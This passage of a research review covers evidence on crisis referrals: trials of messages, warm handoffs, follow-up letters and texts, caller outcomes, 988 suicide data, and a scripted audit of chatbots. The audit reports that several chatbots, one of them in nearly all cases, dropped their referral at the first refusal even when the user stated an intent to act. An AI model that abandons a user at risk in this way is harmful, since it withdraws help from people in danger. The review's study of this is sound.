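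It remains unclear from this research how people in a crisis respond to referral messages. Most of the trials in Bora and colleagues' review studied the general population, and many of the programmes were longer than a few sentences. People with strong suicidal thoughts may be harder to persuade, because of help negation, or easier, because they need help now. Koko found no sign that its messages worked better or worse for people who had suicidal thoughts, plans or past attempts, but it had too few people in each group to rule out a difference.

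### No trial inside an AI chatbot

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published trial that randomly assigned different referral messages to users of a language-model chatbot and then measured who contacted a crisis service. The KokoBot trial comes closest, but KokoBot followed a script and its users mostly tapped buttons. The wider evidence is also limited. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults. Only three concerned outreach messages, and only the Dutch trial tested replies to people's barriers.

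Trials of mental health chatbots have measured outcomes other than whether people act on a referral. Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, ran a randomised trial of scripted chatbots with 285 participants, including a comparison group, and measured how well people cared for themselves and how they felt. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, pools results on whether chatbots reduce mental health problems. A chatbot could reduce those problems without getting anyone to call for help.

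It is hard to predict whether barrier messages would work better or worse in an AI chatbot than they did at Koko. A language model can respond to any reason a user gives, not just the five on a menu, and can ask the user to explain it. But more than half of Koko's reluctant users just wanted to chat, and an AI chatbot already gives them that, so they may have less reason to contact the crisis line it recommends.

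Operators could find enough users for a trial quickly. Koko needed six weeks to reach 1,580 people in a possible crisis. At the rate OpenAI estimated in October 2025, that many ChatGPT users would show signs of suicidal planning or intent in about 15 minutes. Getting their consent and learning whether they got through to anyone would take longer.

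## Randomised trials of warm handoffs and follow-up contact

In the Koko and Dutch trials, users still had to contact the service themselves, however well the message answered their doubts. Health services have tried to take some of that work off patients by having the next service ring them or having someone write to them later. Crisis lines have hardly tested either approach. Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, found only two randomised trials among 33 studies published up to May 2018, and the stronger one tested a training course for counsellors. The best trials of connecting patients to the next service come from stop-smoking services.

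### When the service makes the call

American clinics often give smokers the number of a quitline, a telephone service that helps people quit, but most of those smokers never call it. *Ask-Advise-Connect* (Vidrine, Shete and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in ten family practices in Houston. Staff at all ten asked patients whether they smoked and briefly advised smokers to stop. At five practices, chosen at random, they then offered smokers a card with the quitline's number. At the other five, they offered to send the smoker's name and phone number to the quitline, which called within 48 hours. At the practices that offered to send these details, 7.8% of all identified smokers enrolled in treatment, compared with 0.6% at the practices that offered cards.

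In *Efficacy of Ask Advise Connect in a Safety Net Healthcare System* (2013), the same team repeated the trial in ten clinics whose patients mostly had low incomes and found an even wider gap, 14.7% against 0.5%. These percentages include smokers who turned down the offer, which makes them more useful to a chatbot operator than a success rate among only those who accepted. In the clinics that handed out cards, 56 of 10,722 smokers spoke to the quitline, compared with 1,707 of 7,237 in the other clinics.

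Of the few patients who rang the quitline themselves, 95% enrolled, compared with 62% of those whom the quitline rang. Ringing people therefore reaches some who don't want the service after all, but it still produced about 30 times the enrolment rate of leaving patients to ring. Nurses may not have screened patients equally thoroughly in the two sets of clinics, and two of the paper's authors worked for the company that ran the quitline, but neither problem could plausibly explain a gap of that size.

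The approach also reached people with mental health problems. *‘Quitlink’*, a randomised trial among users of mental health services, offered 54 people a referral in which the quitline would call them, and 45 received calls. In the control group, only 6 of 55 people contacted the quitline themselves. The referral group was also offered a better service, with a dedicated counsellor and nicotine replacement, so the quitline's calling first may not explain the whole difference.

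Helpers make less difference when the person still has a lot to do after the call. 2-1-1 is an American phone line that directs people to local services such as food banks and housing help. *Evaluation of a 2-1-1 Telephone Navigation Program to Increase Cancer Control Behaviors* (2022) reports a trial of 1,554 Texas callers who needed cancer screening, a vaccination for a daughter or help to stop smoking. Some got only a referral, while others also got help by phone from a trained navigator. Having a navigator raised the odds of completing at least one of the services by 38%. This is a useful gain but much smaller than the quitline results, probably because a mammogram requires an appointment and travel. A crisis line is more like a quitline, since the service starts as soon as the person begins talking.

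### Whether a connection improves the outcome

A warm handoff can connect almost every patient to a follow-up service. Richter, Faseru and colleagues (2016) studied hospital patients who planned to stay off cigarettes in *Warm Handoff Versus Fax Referral for Linking Hospitalized Smokers to Quitlines*. For half of them, a counsellor rang the quitline from the bedside and handed the patient the phone. For the rest, the hospital faxed a referral on the day they went home. The quitline enrolled 99.6% of the warm handoff group and 59.6% of the fax group. Six months later, tests confirmed that 25.4% of the warm handoff group and 25.3% of the fax group were not smoking.

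With 1,054 participants, the trial is unlikely to have missed a large benefit. However, the groups differed in more than the phone call. According to *Fidelity monitoring across the seven studies in the Consortium of Hospitals*, patients in the warm-handoff group got a shortened bedside session, while the fax group got the usual counselling. The fax group was also more likely to use medication after leaving hospital (32% against 25%). A handoff may lose some of its benefit if it shortens a useful conversation.

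In *Quitline Tobacco Interventions in Hospitalized Patients* (2016), Warner, Nolan and colleagues randomised 600 smokers at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals in Minnesota to five minutes of advice with no connection to a quitline, or five minutes of help reaching one, by handoff or fax. In the quitline group, 65% completed the intake call and about 43% had a first coaching session. At six months, 24% of each group said they were not smoking.

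Many people also drop out soon after a successful connection. *Quitline treatment dose predicts cessation outcomes* found that most smokers who enrolled through the Houston approach received little or no treatment, and that those who received more were much more likely to quit. Smokers who are keener to quit probably stay in treatment longer, so the treatment may explain only part of that difference.

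A single conversation might matter more to someone in a suicidal crisis than to a smoker, because the danger can pass within hours. But a chatbot operator cannot assume that a completed transfer has made the user safer, because a transfer can help no more than the service that receives it, and Hoffberg and colleagues concluded that there was no high-quality evidence that crisis lines are effective.

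### Introductions in primary care

Warm handoffs are most familiar in clinics where mental health staff work alongside family doctors, and a doctor can introduce a patient to one of them during the visit. The evidence for warm handoffs is thin. Taylor and Minkovitz (2021), in *Warm Handoffs for Improving Client Receipt of Services*, screened more than 32,000 titles and abstracts from health and social services and found only five relevant studies, most of them on people with drug or alcohol problems. Three of the five showed that more people received the service with a warm handoff.

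The largest clinic study described here found no benefit from warm handoffs. Pace, Gergen-Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Warm Handoffs and Attendance at Initial Integrated Behavioral Health Appointments*, examined the records of 2,690 patients referred within a Boston hospital that mainly serves people on low incomes. Doctors had arranged an introduction for 21% of them. Overall, 40% attended their first appointment, and those introduced were no more likely to attend than the rest (odds ratio 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.18). The wait mattered more, as patients were more likely to come if the appointment was within 30 days, and more likely still if it was the same day.

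In *Brief introductions to increase engagement with integrated psychology services in primary care*, Tobin, DePascale and colleagues (2025) found the opposite among 171 patients. Of those who briefly met a member of the psychology team, 80.3% later completed a visit, compared with 57.1% of those who did not.

Neither study was randomised, and they are probably biased in opposite directions. The Boston doctors may have saved introductions for patients they expected to miss the appointment, which would hide a benefit. In the smaller study, patients who stayed to meet the psychology team may have been keener to begin with, which would exaggerate a benefit. The patient's language may also matter, as *Developing an innovative pediatric integrated mental health care program* cites research in which warm handoffs worked less well for adults whose main language was Spanish.

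In *Examining the Utility of a Telehealth Warm Handoff in Integrated Primary Care* (2023), Fountaine, Iyar and Lutes asked 560 Canadian undergraduates to imagine themselves in a video appointment and randomly assigned each to see one of three referrals. Students who saw the doctor introduce a psychologist on screen rated themselves more likely to accept the referral and to continue treatment than students referred from an ordinary practice to an outside service. An ordinary referral to a psychologist in the same clinic also raised the stated likelihood of continuing, so the introduction cannot account for all of that effect. As in the Dutch helpline trial, these are stated intentions, and people may not act on them.

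### Letters to people who had refused care

*A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) reports the best-known trial of follow-up contact. Between 1969 and 1974, researchers in San Francisco interviewed 3,005 depressed or suicidal patients in psychiatric hospitals for two to four hours each. Thirty days after discharge, 843 of them had refused further treatment or dropped out of it. The researchers randomly assigned 389 of these patients to receive letters and 454 to receive nothing.

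In each letter, the person who had interviewed the patient hoped that things were going well and said the staff would be glad to hear back, but asked for nothing. The researchers varied the wording, typed every letter individually and responded to anything the patient had written. They sent 24 letters to each patient: one a month for four months, one every two months for the next eight months, and one every three months for the next four years.

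After two years, about 1.7% of the people who got letters had died by suicide, compared with 3.6% of those who did not. This result is fragile because it depends on Motto and Bostrom's use of a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. Their p-value was 0.043, but an ordinary two-sided test would give about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Over the full five years, the difference was not significant even with the one-sided test. After 15 years, slightly more of the people who got letters had died by suicide (6.4% against 5.7%).

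Motto and Bostrom suggest that contact protected people while it was frequent and that the protection faded as the letters became less frequent. The pattern fits that explanation, but the results in the first two years could also have been due to chance. An older report by the Suicide Prevention Resource Center (SPRC) counted this trial as one of only two that had by then shown fewer deaths by suicide, both of which followed up patients after acute care.

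The trial excluded another 223 patients who had died within 30 days of discharge, could not be found or did not answer three inquiries. Of this group, 15.7% died by suicide within five years, more than twice the share in any other group. The early deaths inflate that figure, but it is still a reason not to assume that people who don't reply are well.

### Texts, postcards and calls

Later trials used cheaper and faster ways to keep in touch. *Brief contact interventions as suicide prevention strategies* describes the largest trial covered here, a French one that combined several of these methods.

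The ALGOS trial, reported in a 2021 paper, recruited 1,040 people at 23 hospitals after a suicide attempt. Half received usual care. In the other half, people who had made a first attempt received a card with crisis contacts, and people with earlier attempts received a phone call, followed by postcards if the call failed or they were in crisis.

*Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)* (Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a service much closer to what a chatbot operator could run. The trial enrolled 804 people who had come to three Sydney hospitals after harming themselves. All received the usual care, and 373 also received nine text messages over a year. The texts used the person's name, expressed concern and encouraged them to phone a crisis team or helpline if they needed to. Recipients knew the messages were automated and that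 they could not reply.

The table lists the trials' outcomes separately. It includes an earlier programme, described by Motto and Bostrom, in which staff visited people at home after a suicide attempt to encourage them to accept outpatient treatment. A dash means the source gives no result.

| Contact | Attendance at care | Repeat attempts or self-harm | Deaths by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home visits, described by Motto and Bostrom | 53%, against 43% | No significant difference after one year | – |
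| Letters, Motto and Bostrom | – | – | 1.7% against 3.6% at two years; 3.9% against 4.6% at five |
| Cards, calls and postcards (ALGOS) | – | 12.8% against 17.2% at six months | Counted with attempts |
| Automated texts, Stevens and colleagues | – | 22% fewer episodes over two years; no change in time to the first | None, against four |

The ALGOS percentages leave out about 140 people, presumably because the researchers did not know what had happened to them. Even with them excluded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in sixteen.

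The Sydney result is harder to interpret. The text group made 123 fewer return visits for self-harm, but its members were about as likely as the control group to harm themselves again, and those who did so repeated about as soon. The texts therefore seem to have reduced the number of further episodes rather than the number of people who had them. A few people who return many times can strongly affect the total number of visits. The first text also arrived a month after discharge, too late to prevent the earliest repeats. All four deaths were in the control group, which would happen about one time in twelve if the texts had no effect.

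Stevens and colleagues asked only the text group for consent and excluded those who refused, so the two groups may have differed from the start. This probably did not make the texts look more effective than they were, because the people excluded from the trial were, if anything, slightly less likely to harm themselves again.

Trials of other electronic messages have had worse results. Stevens and colleagues cite a trial of texts to US military personnel that found no significant effect on suicidal thoughts, attempts or emergency visits, and a trial of emails to veterans that found no benefit either.

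They also cite two reviews that pooled earlier trials. One covered brief contact by any method and found somewhat lower odds of repeat self-harm (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.04) and of suicide (0.58, 0.24 to 1.38), but both intervals include no effect. In three studies of letters or postcards, the number of self-harm episodes fell by about a third, which resembles the Sydney pattern. The other review covered a wider range of brief help in emergency and acute care, including safety planning combined with later contact, and found clearly lower odds of a suicide attempt (0.69, 0.53 to 0.89). This is the most encouraging pooled result, but it cannot show how much follow-up calls add to a safety plan.

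Most of these trials were too small to be conclusive. According to Stevens and colleagues, about 16% of people treated in hospital for self-harm repeat it within a year. At that rate, a trial would need roughly 6,000 people in each group to reliably detect an odds ratio of 0.87.

### What may do the work

The quitline trials suggest that who has to act first matters more than hearing a human voice. Smokers given a card had to ring the quitline themselves, but they would have spoken to the same counsellors as everyone else. A faxed referral with no introduction still enrolled six in ten of the motivated patients in Richter's trial.

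Follow-up does not seem to need a voice either, since the San Francisco letters and the Sydney texts had none. A reminder may help by putting the number in front of someone at the right moment. SIAM, a French trial of automated texts after a suicide attempt, offers three examples. *Toward mHealth Brief Contact Interventions in Suicide Prevention* (Berrouiguet, Larsen and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who received her fifth text on a day of intense suicidal thoughts, immediately rang the number in it, and was in emergency care within an hour. Two men rang three and six days after a text.

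The researchers chose these three cases from 244 patients because they illustrated the texts prompting a call, so they don't show how often that happens, though the full trial could. The trial's registry entry, CHRU Brest's *Short message system SMS monitoring intended for the suicidal patients*, lists 530 participants, and its protocol, *SIAM (Suicide intervention assisted by messages)*, makes repeat attempts within six months the main outcome. The main results do not appear to have been published.

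Adding a reminder to a referral does not always help. Brown School's *Women Seeking Help for Unmet Needs Often Overdue for Cervical Cancer Screenings* describes 211 women who called the 2-1-1 helpline and needed a smear test. Within a month, 29.6% of those with a personal navigator had contacted a clinic, compared with 15.1% of those who got only a phone referral and 13.4% of those who also got a printed reminder. With about 70 women in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the reminder.

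Motto and Bostrom thought their letters worked by making people feel connected to someone who remembered them. About a quarter of the recipients wrote back warmly. One had assumed the hospital's concern ended at discharge and was surprised to hear from it, and another regretted throwing the previous letter away. Eleven asked for the letters to stop. Although the letters asked for nothing, they also gave people someone to write to, and some patients and families who were embarrassed, or did not know how to return to treatment, asked the research staff for help.

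None of these trials compared the same message sent by a person and by a machine, so they cannot show how much it matters that somebody really remembers the recipient.

### An automated message from an assistant

In the Sydney trial, people who knew that the texts were automated still had fewer repeat episodes, so an assistant's follow-up messages may help without pretending that a person is thinking of the user. However, a mental health clinician had already assessed these patients in hospital and explained the messages to them. SIAM's texts also named the patient's doctor and the date of the next appointment. A chatbot's message would usually not be connected to a clinician or an appointment.

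The patients in these trials also had other care. In Sydney, this usually included contact from a hospital or community mental health service within 24 hours of discharge. A message might matter more to a chatbot user who has told nobody else, because it is the only one they receive, or it might matter less because no care follows it.

SIAM sent its first text after 48 hours because most repeat attempts happen within a month of leaving hospital. That is also about when 988 centres first follow up. Without SIAM's results, there is no trial evidence here for a text that early, so the case for a chatbot message the next morning rests on crisis-line practice and the timing of repeat attempts.

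Whether to allow replies is a harder design question. SIAM's software could receive them, but the researchers turned that feature off so that no message from someone in crisis would go unanswered, and so that patients would phone or come in. A chatbot can answer at any hour, which reduces the risk of unanswered messages. But it makes it harder to get users to contact a person, because a message that opens a new chat may lead them back to the chatbot instead.

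A sensible message to the man in Ohio on Wednesday morning would say that it is automated, ask whether he managed to text his sister, and give him a way to reach a person. It should not mention suicide, since someone else may see his phone. If he had agreed to the message on Tuesday night, it would also be a follow-up that the product could promise and deliver.

The quitline approach may be worth testing first, because it had the largest effect on whether people reached the service and does not need the chatbot to make an introduction. The assistant would ask whether the user wants a call from a counsellor and, if so, pass on their number. A crisis line would have to agree to make those calls, and to make them much sooner than the quitline's 48 hours. It would also need more staff, as Vidrine and colleagues said quitlines would if every clinic adopted their method. Some people would still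 refuse. Smokers risk little by giving a quitline their number, but a suicidal person who fears a police visit may see the request as the first step towards one.

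## What people do after a referral: observational studies

Few trials have included people in crisis, so most of what we know about what they do after a referral comes from search logs, interviews and medical records. In these observational studies, researchers record what people do without randomly assigning them to groups. They can count how many people acted on a referral, but usually can't tell how many would have looked for help without the referral.

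### Notices and advertisements on search pages

Search engines were directing people to helplines long before chatbots did. Since 2010 they have gradually added a notice with a helpline's details above the results of suicide-related searches. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) studied Bing and Google searches in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. People who clicked on the notice were about as likely to search for suicide again as people who did not (38.6% against 40.1%). Of those who clicked on it, 83.7% also clicked on other links on the page.

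The closest thing to a control group came from Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Google displayed a notice and Bing did not. Later searches about suicide did not differ clearly between the two search engines' users in either place. But the Hong Kong percentages are consistent with samples of only 23 Bing users and 28 Google users, so the comparison there could have missed even a large effect. The main statistical model's estimate was also too uncertain to be useful. Bing showed notices in two of the places and not in the other two, so the model apparently could not separate the effect of a notice from the effect of living in a particular place.

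Cheng and Yom-Tov conclude that the notices do no harm and that any improvement in search behaviour is small. It would be safer to say they found no sign of harm. Their data also can't show whether anyone called the number, because search logs don't record phone calls. Yom-Tov worked for Microsoft, which runs Bing.

The wording of a referral may matter more for some people than for others. In *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement*, Onie, Armstrong and colleagues (2024) ran two sets of Google advertisements in Australia that led to a website with personal stories and links to support services. One set opened with lines such as "Are you feeling suicidal?" and the other with lines such as "Find the right support for you."

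Among people who searched for signs of distress such as "feeling so alone" or "debt", 2.8% of views of the explicit advertisements led to a click, compared with 5.1% for the others. The explicit advertisements had higher click rates among people who searched for help with suicidal thoughts (8.9% against 6.3%) and among people who searched for phrases such as "I want to die" (4.9% against 3.5%), although the second difference just missed statistical significance. One passage in the paper swaps the last two pairs of percentages, but the paper's ratios and later comparisons support the figures above.

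One set ran in March 2022 and the other in August, so something else that changed in between could explain part of the difference. Only about 1% of views led to any of the actions that Onie and colleagues counted as a success, and one of those was staying on the website for more than two minutes. Still, the pattern is a reason for a chatbot to name suicide plainly when the user has already done so. When someone has written only about debt or loneliness, a chatbot, unlike an advertisement, can ask about suicidal thoughts before it shows a suicide hotline.

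### How many callers use the services they are given

In *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, Gould, Munfakh and colleagues interviewed 654 people by phone who had called 16 American crisis centres in 2006 and 2007. The interviews took place on average two weeks after the call, and 376 of the callers had been suicidal when they called. Overall, 41.9% had followed up a referral from the counsellor.

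That figure covers every kind of referral, including other phone services and social services. Of the 403 callers whom counsellors referred to mental health care, 35.0% went where the counsellor suggested and another 16.6% found a comparable service by themselves, so about half got some care. Two-thirds of callers followed a referral back to a current or former provider, but only 15.8% followed one to a new provider. A chatbot user who has no therapist and receives a list of clinics is in much the same position as callers referred to a new provider.

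Counsellors also gave 237 callers the details of another phone service, and 28% of them used it. This is the closest match to a chatbot giving someone a hotline number, but the rate would probably be lower for chatbot users, because these callers had all already shown that they were willing to phone a stranger.

Among callers referred to mental health care, 57.4% of those with health insurance used a service, compared with 40.0% of those without. The gap was much wider between callers who were already in treatment when they called (76.7%) and those who were not (26.1%). Neither comparison shows how much the referral itself achieved, because people in treatment may simply have kept their next appointment, and two-thirds of those who used a service did not see anyone new.

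Suicidal callers to crisis lines were no less likely than other callers to use mental health care after a referral (51.9% against 51.2%). Gould and colleagues point out that this does not support the idea of help negation, the tendency of suicidal people to refuse help. But the study could not include people who avoid all help, because they would not have called a crisis line.

Of the 195 callers who used no mental health service, 43 did not remember the referral. Forgetting is less likely when the referral is written. The researchers asked 141 of the others what had stopped them. Of these, 53.2% thought the problem would pass or that they could handle it without treatment, 34.0% mentioned money or insurance, and 30.5% distrusted mental health services or feared stigma.

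Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study that used medical records, which are a better source than memory. It matched 13,444 callers to the US veterans' crisis line with their records in the veterans' health system. Within a week of the referral, 91% of callers who had used the system before had come in for care, as had 71% of those who had not. So many may have come in because the crisis line and the clinics belong to the same government department, and counsellors can pass a caller's case to a suicide prevention coordinator. But the study had no comparison group, and some of the visits may have been unrelated to the call.

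### Young people after a text chat

krisenchat is a German service through which people under 25 can message a trained volunteer. If they need more help, the counsellor recommends a person or service. In one example, a 20-year-old woman writes about an argument with her father and later reveals that he is violent. The counsellor asks what help she wants and where she lives, finds a local women's organisation, and agrees with her how she will get in touch.

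Baldofski, Kohls and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, surveyed 247 users four weeks after a counsellor had recommended further help. Of these, 120 (48.6%) had contacted the recommended person or service, and 87 had already had or arranged an appointment or a talk. Counsellors had advised one in five to talk to their parents, so not every recommendation was for professional care. Among those who had contacted nobody, common reasons included stigma, wanting to cope alone, and families who disapproved of mental health services.

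The 247 respondents were a small part of the people who had asked for help. krisenchat received 10,614 requests during the study, but the researchers sent the four-week survey to only 539 users. These users had completed an earlier survey, agreed to further contact, and been recommended by a counsellor. The researchers also meant to exclude anyone at risk of abuse or neglect, and dropped 33 such users who had answered by mistake. About half of the remaining 506 did not reply. The share of the 506 who sought help would be 24% if none of the non-respondents had done so, and 75% if all of them had.

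Users who had contacted someone were more confident in their ability to solve problems than those who had not. Baldofski and colleagues measured confidence only at the four-week survey, so confidence may have led people to seek help, or getting help may have made them more confident. The two groups did not differ in how helpful they had found the chat, so satisfaction scores may be a poor way to judge whether a referral worked.

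The table puts these rates side by side. They are not directly comparable, because the groups, the services and the time allowed all differ.

| Who received the referral | Where to | Share who went | How the researchers knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crisis-line callers | A new mental health provider | 15.8% | Interview after about two weeks |
| US crisis-line callers | Another phone service | 28% | Interview after about two weeks |
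| US crisis-line callers | A current or former mental health provider | 66.7% | Interview after about two weeks |
| krisenchat users | A recommended person or service | 48.6% | Online survey after four weeks |
| US veterans with no recent care in the system | The veterans' health system | 71% | Medical records over one week |

### What callers say about the help

Whether a referral is worth following also depends on the service it leads to. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal adults who had called 12 American crisis centres in 2020 and 2021. Of these, 97.7% said the call had helped and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, either a little or a lot. The calls took place before the number changed to 988, although Pew Charitable Trusts presents these figures as ratings of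 988.

A 2018 evaluation of follow-up contact had similar results. It covered 550 callers and 41 counsellors at six centres. Of the callers interviewed, 79.6% said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and 90.6% said it had kept them safe.

Response bias arises when the people who answer differ from those who don't. In the 2020–21 study, counsellors chose which callers to invite and did so at the end of the call, so anyone who had hung up in anger was never asked. They also left out callers who needed emergency services. Interviewers tried to reach 620 eligible people and interviewed 437. If the call had stopped none of the other 183, the 88% would fall to about 62%. The true figure is probably higher than 62%, but how much higher is unknown.

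Recall is also a problem, because the interviews took place 13 days after the call on average, and in some cases more than three months after. By then, people may have judged the call by how things turned out. Anyone who had died could not be interviewed.

Callers also had to judge what they would have done without the call, which is hard to know. When asked how likely they had been to act on their suicidal thoughts, 111 people said "not at all likely". Yet when asked whether the call had stopped them, only 44 people in the whole study said the question did not apply because they had not been at risk. More than 50 people must therefore have said both that they were not at all likely to act and that the call had stopped them. Their answers are good evidence that they valued the call, but they don't show how many suicides it prevented.

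How researchers ask also affects the answers they get. Gould and colleagues note that only 66.8% of suicidal people who used the network's online chat called it helpful in an automated survey. Chat users may differ from phone callers, but it is also easier to criticize a service on a web form than to a friendly interviewer.

Other researchers have listened to calls instead of interviewing callers. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study of 1,206 calls to suicide prevention centres in Quebec. The urgency of the caller's suicidal thoughts did not change in 76% of calls, fell in 16% and rose in about 8%. This doesn't contradict the interviews, because a caller can find a conversation helpful without becoming less suicidal during it.

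The nine studies of telephone lifelines in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* all reported less suicidal distress after the call. But people tend to call when they feel at their worst, and many would feel somewhat better a few hours or weeks later even if nobody had answered. Without a comparison group, researchers can't separate that recovery from the effect of the call.

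In the 2020–21 interviews, 40.8% of callers said they had thought about suicide again since the call, which is a good reason for follow-up contact. About half of the callers had received a referral to mental health care, and they were no less likely than the rest to have suicidal thoughts again. Counsellors may have given referrals to the callers who needed them most, which could hide a benefit. Callers who felt that the counsellor had listened and worked with them on their problems had suicidal thoughts again less often, but people who were already recovering may also remember the counsellor more kindly.

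### Suicide rates after the launch of 988

Counting deaths does not rely on callers' memories, but it can mislead in other ways. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study in Hong Kong in which older people who used a helpline died by suicide at 2.6 times the rate of older people in general. The helpline probably did not cause this, since people at higher risk are more likely to use one.

Studying a whole population avoids that difficulty. In April 2026, Patel, Liu and Jena published a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* on suicides among Americans aged 15 to 34, which AJMC's *988 Lifeline Launch Linked to 11% Drop in Youth Suicide Deaths* (2026) describes in detail. They used deaths from 1999 onwards to project how many suicides there would have been if earlier trends had continued after July 2022, when 988 replaced the old ten-digit number. They projected 39,901 deaths by the end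 of 2024, but 35,529 occurred, which is 4,372 or 11.0% fewer (95% confidence interval 8.7% to 13.1%).

Several checks support a link with 988. Suicides fell less (4.5%) among people aged 65 and over, who are less likely to use the line. Deaths from cancer, which a crisis line should not affect, did not change significantly. In England, which had no similar change to its crisis lines, suicides among young people did not fall in the same way. The result also held when the researchers left the pandemic years out of the projection.

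The comparison between states is harder to interpret. In the ten states where answered calls grew most, by 146%, youth suicides were 18.2% below the projection. In the ten where calls grew least, by 24%, they were 10.6% below it. A straight line through those two points would put suicides about 9% below the projection in a state where calls had not grown. This crude calculation suggests that either something other than 988 caused much of the decline or the number of calls is a poor measure of what 988 did. The second explanation is plausible because the network also added a text service and began answering many more of its online chats.

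In Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline*, Michiko Ueda-Ballmer, a mental health policy researcher at Syracuse University who was not involved in the study, points out that states with more 988 use may also be investing more in other kinds of suicide prevention. Patel and his colleagues likewise caution that their study can't prove cause and effect, so Pew Charitable Trusts goes too far in calling the 4,372 "lives saved".

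Even if 988 did prevent many of those deaths, the study examined the short phone number, more than $1.5 billion in funding and the extra counsellors together, and it included people who reached the line by any route. It strengthens the case for getting a suicidal chatbot user through to 988, but it can't show how often a chatbot's referral does so.

### Contacts that begin with a chatbot

Crisis lines could ask the people who contact them what sent them there. As of early December 2026, none appears to have published a count of contacts that came from AI chatbots, though staff at several have noticed a change.

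According to the most specific report, Casey's *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people* (2026), the Irish messaging service spunout is seeing more young people referred by chatbots, and they arrive more distressed than others. The service said that they take longer to calm and that it contacts the emergency services when it can't calm them. In India, The South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (2026) reported that callers to the national helpline Tele MANAS increasingly arrive after talking to a chatbot. The helpline has taken more than 3.4 million calls since 2022, but the report does not give the share that followed a chatbot conversation. Idaho's 988 centre told Boise State Public Radio (2026) that it was hearing more often about people relying on AI for support in a crisis, but this does not mean that a chatbot referred them.

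These reports suggest that some people act on a chatbot's referral. The greater distress in Ireland could mean that chatbots keep young people talking until they are in a worse state. It could equally mean that chatbots recommend a helpline mainly to the most distressed users, or persuade some very distressed people to seek help when they would otherwise have told nobody. Staff could begin to tell these explanations apart by asking people how long they had been talking to the chatbot and whether they had contacted a helpline before.

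Official American figures don't show how people found 988. According to GAO, SAMHSA judges the line's capacity mainly by the number of contacts, the share answered and the time taken to answer. Total contacts rose by 11.5% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but chatbots are only one possible reason. Even if 988 recorded how people found it, its data would leave out many hotlines. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* reports that only about 200 of the country's 573 hotline centres belonged to the network in 2024.

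OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes local helplines that the company added with its partner ThroughLine and that users can message with one click. OpenAI could count the clicks, but the helplines are independent and it does not monitor those conversations.

The same gap appears in individual cases. ChatGPT recommended 988 to Sophie Rottenberg, whose death is the subject of NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). It is unclear whether she ever contacted 988.

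## Scripted tests of chatbots

In a scripted test, researchers write the user's side of a crisis conversation and record the chatbot's replies. This puts nobody at risk and lets them send the same words to every chatbot, which they could not do with real users. Because no real user takes part, the test cannot show whether someone would take up the help offered.

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a 2026 review, found that most studies sent a chatbot one prepared prompt and had people code its single reply. The audit by Nepal and colleagues appears to be the first to test what chatbots do after the user declines a referral.

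### Ten refusals and a change of subject

Two clinical psychologists on the team wrote 15 opening messages, adapted from a standard scale for rating suicide risk. Five expressed a passive wish to be dead, five expressed active thoughts of suicide, and five stated an intent to act. Each message opened ten conversations with each of the 17 chatbots, for a total of 150 per chatbot.

After the first referral, the script sent a refusal, "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." If the next reply still recommended outside help, the script sent another refusal, up to ten in total. Nepal and colleagues define a chatbot's persistence as the number of refusals after which it still recommended outside help. Once the chatbot stopped referring, or after the tenth refusal, the script asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history, whatever the chatbot replied.

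The chatbots made a referral in 99.7% of first replies, nearly always to a named service, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after it was refused. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through 9.94 refusals on average, compared with 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5. Eight chatbots stopped at the first refusal at least half the time. In 27.4% of all conversations, the chatbot was still recommending outside help after the tenth refusal. Companies' flagship models were no more persistent than their cheaper ones.

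A helper should press harder when the danger is greater, but the chatbots did so only slightly. On average, they kept recommending a referral through 1.26 more refusals after a statement of intent than after a passive wish to be dead. The choice of chatbot mattered far more. Claude Opus 5.5 continued through an average of only 0.01 refusals, so it must have dropped the referral at the first refusal in nearly all of the 50 conversations that began with a statement of intent.

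Severity made more difference after the change of subject. Chatbots brought up outside help again in 68.4% of conversations that opened with suicidal intent and 40.0% of those that opened with a passive wish to be dead. The measure is lenient, since one mention in eleven replies was enough to count.

### Asking without referring, referring without asking

The table covers seven of the 17 chatbots. The last column gives a share of conversations, and the others give shares of the replies that followed a refusal.

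| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Asked about barriers to help | Advised moving means out of reach | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 96.7% | 11.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 1.6% | 97.3% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.1% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 83.2% | 54.7% |
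| ChatGPT default model | 43.1% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 66.1% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 28.5% | 79.9% | 12.2% | 4.2% | 8.0% |
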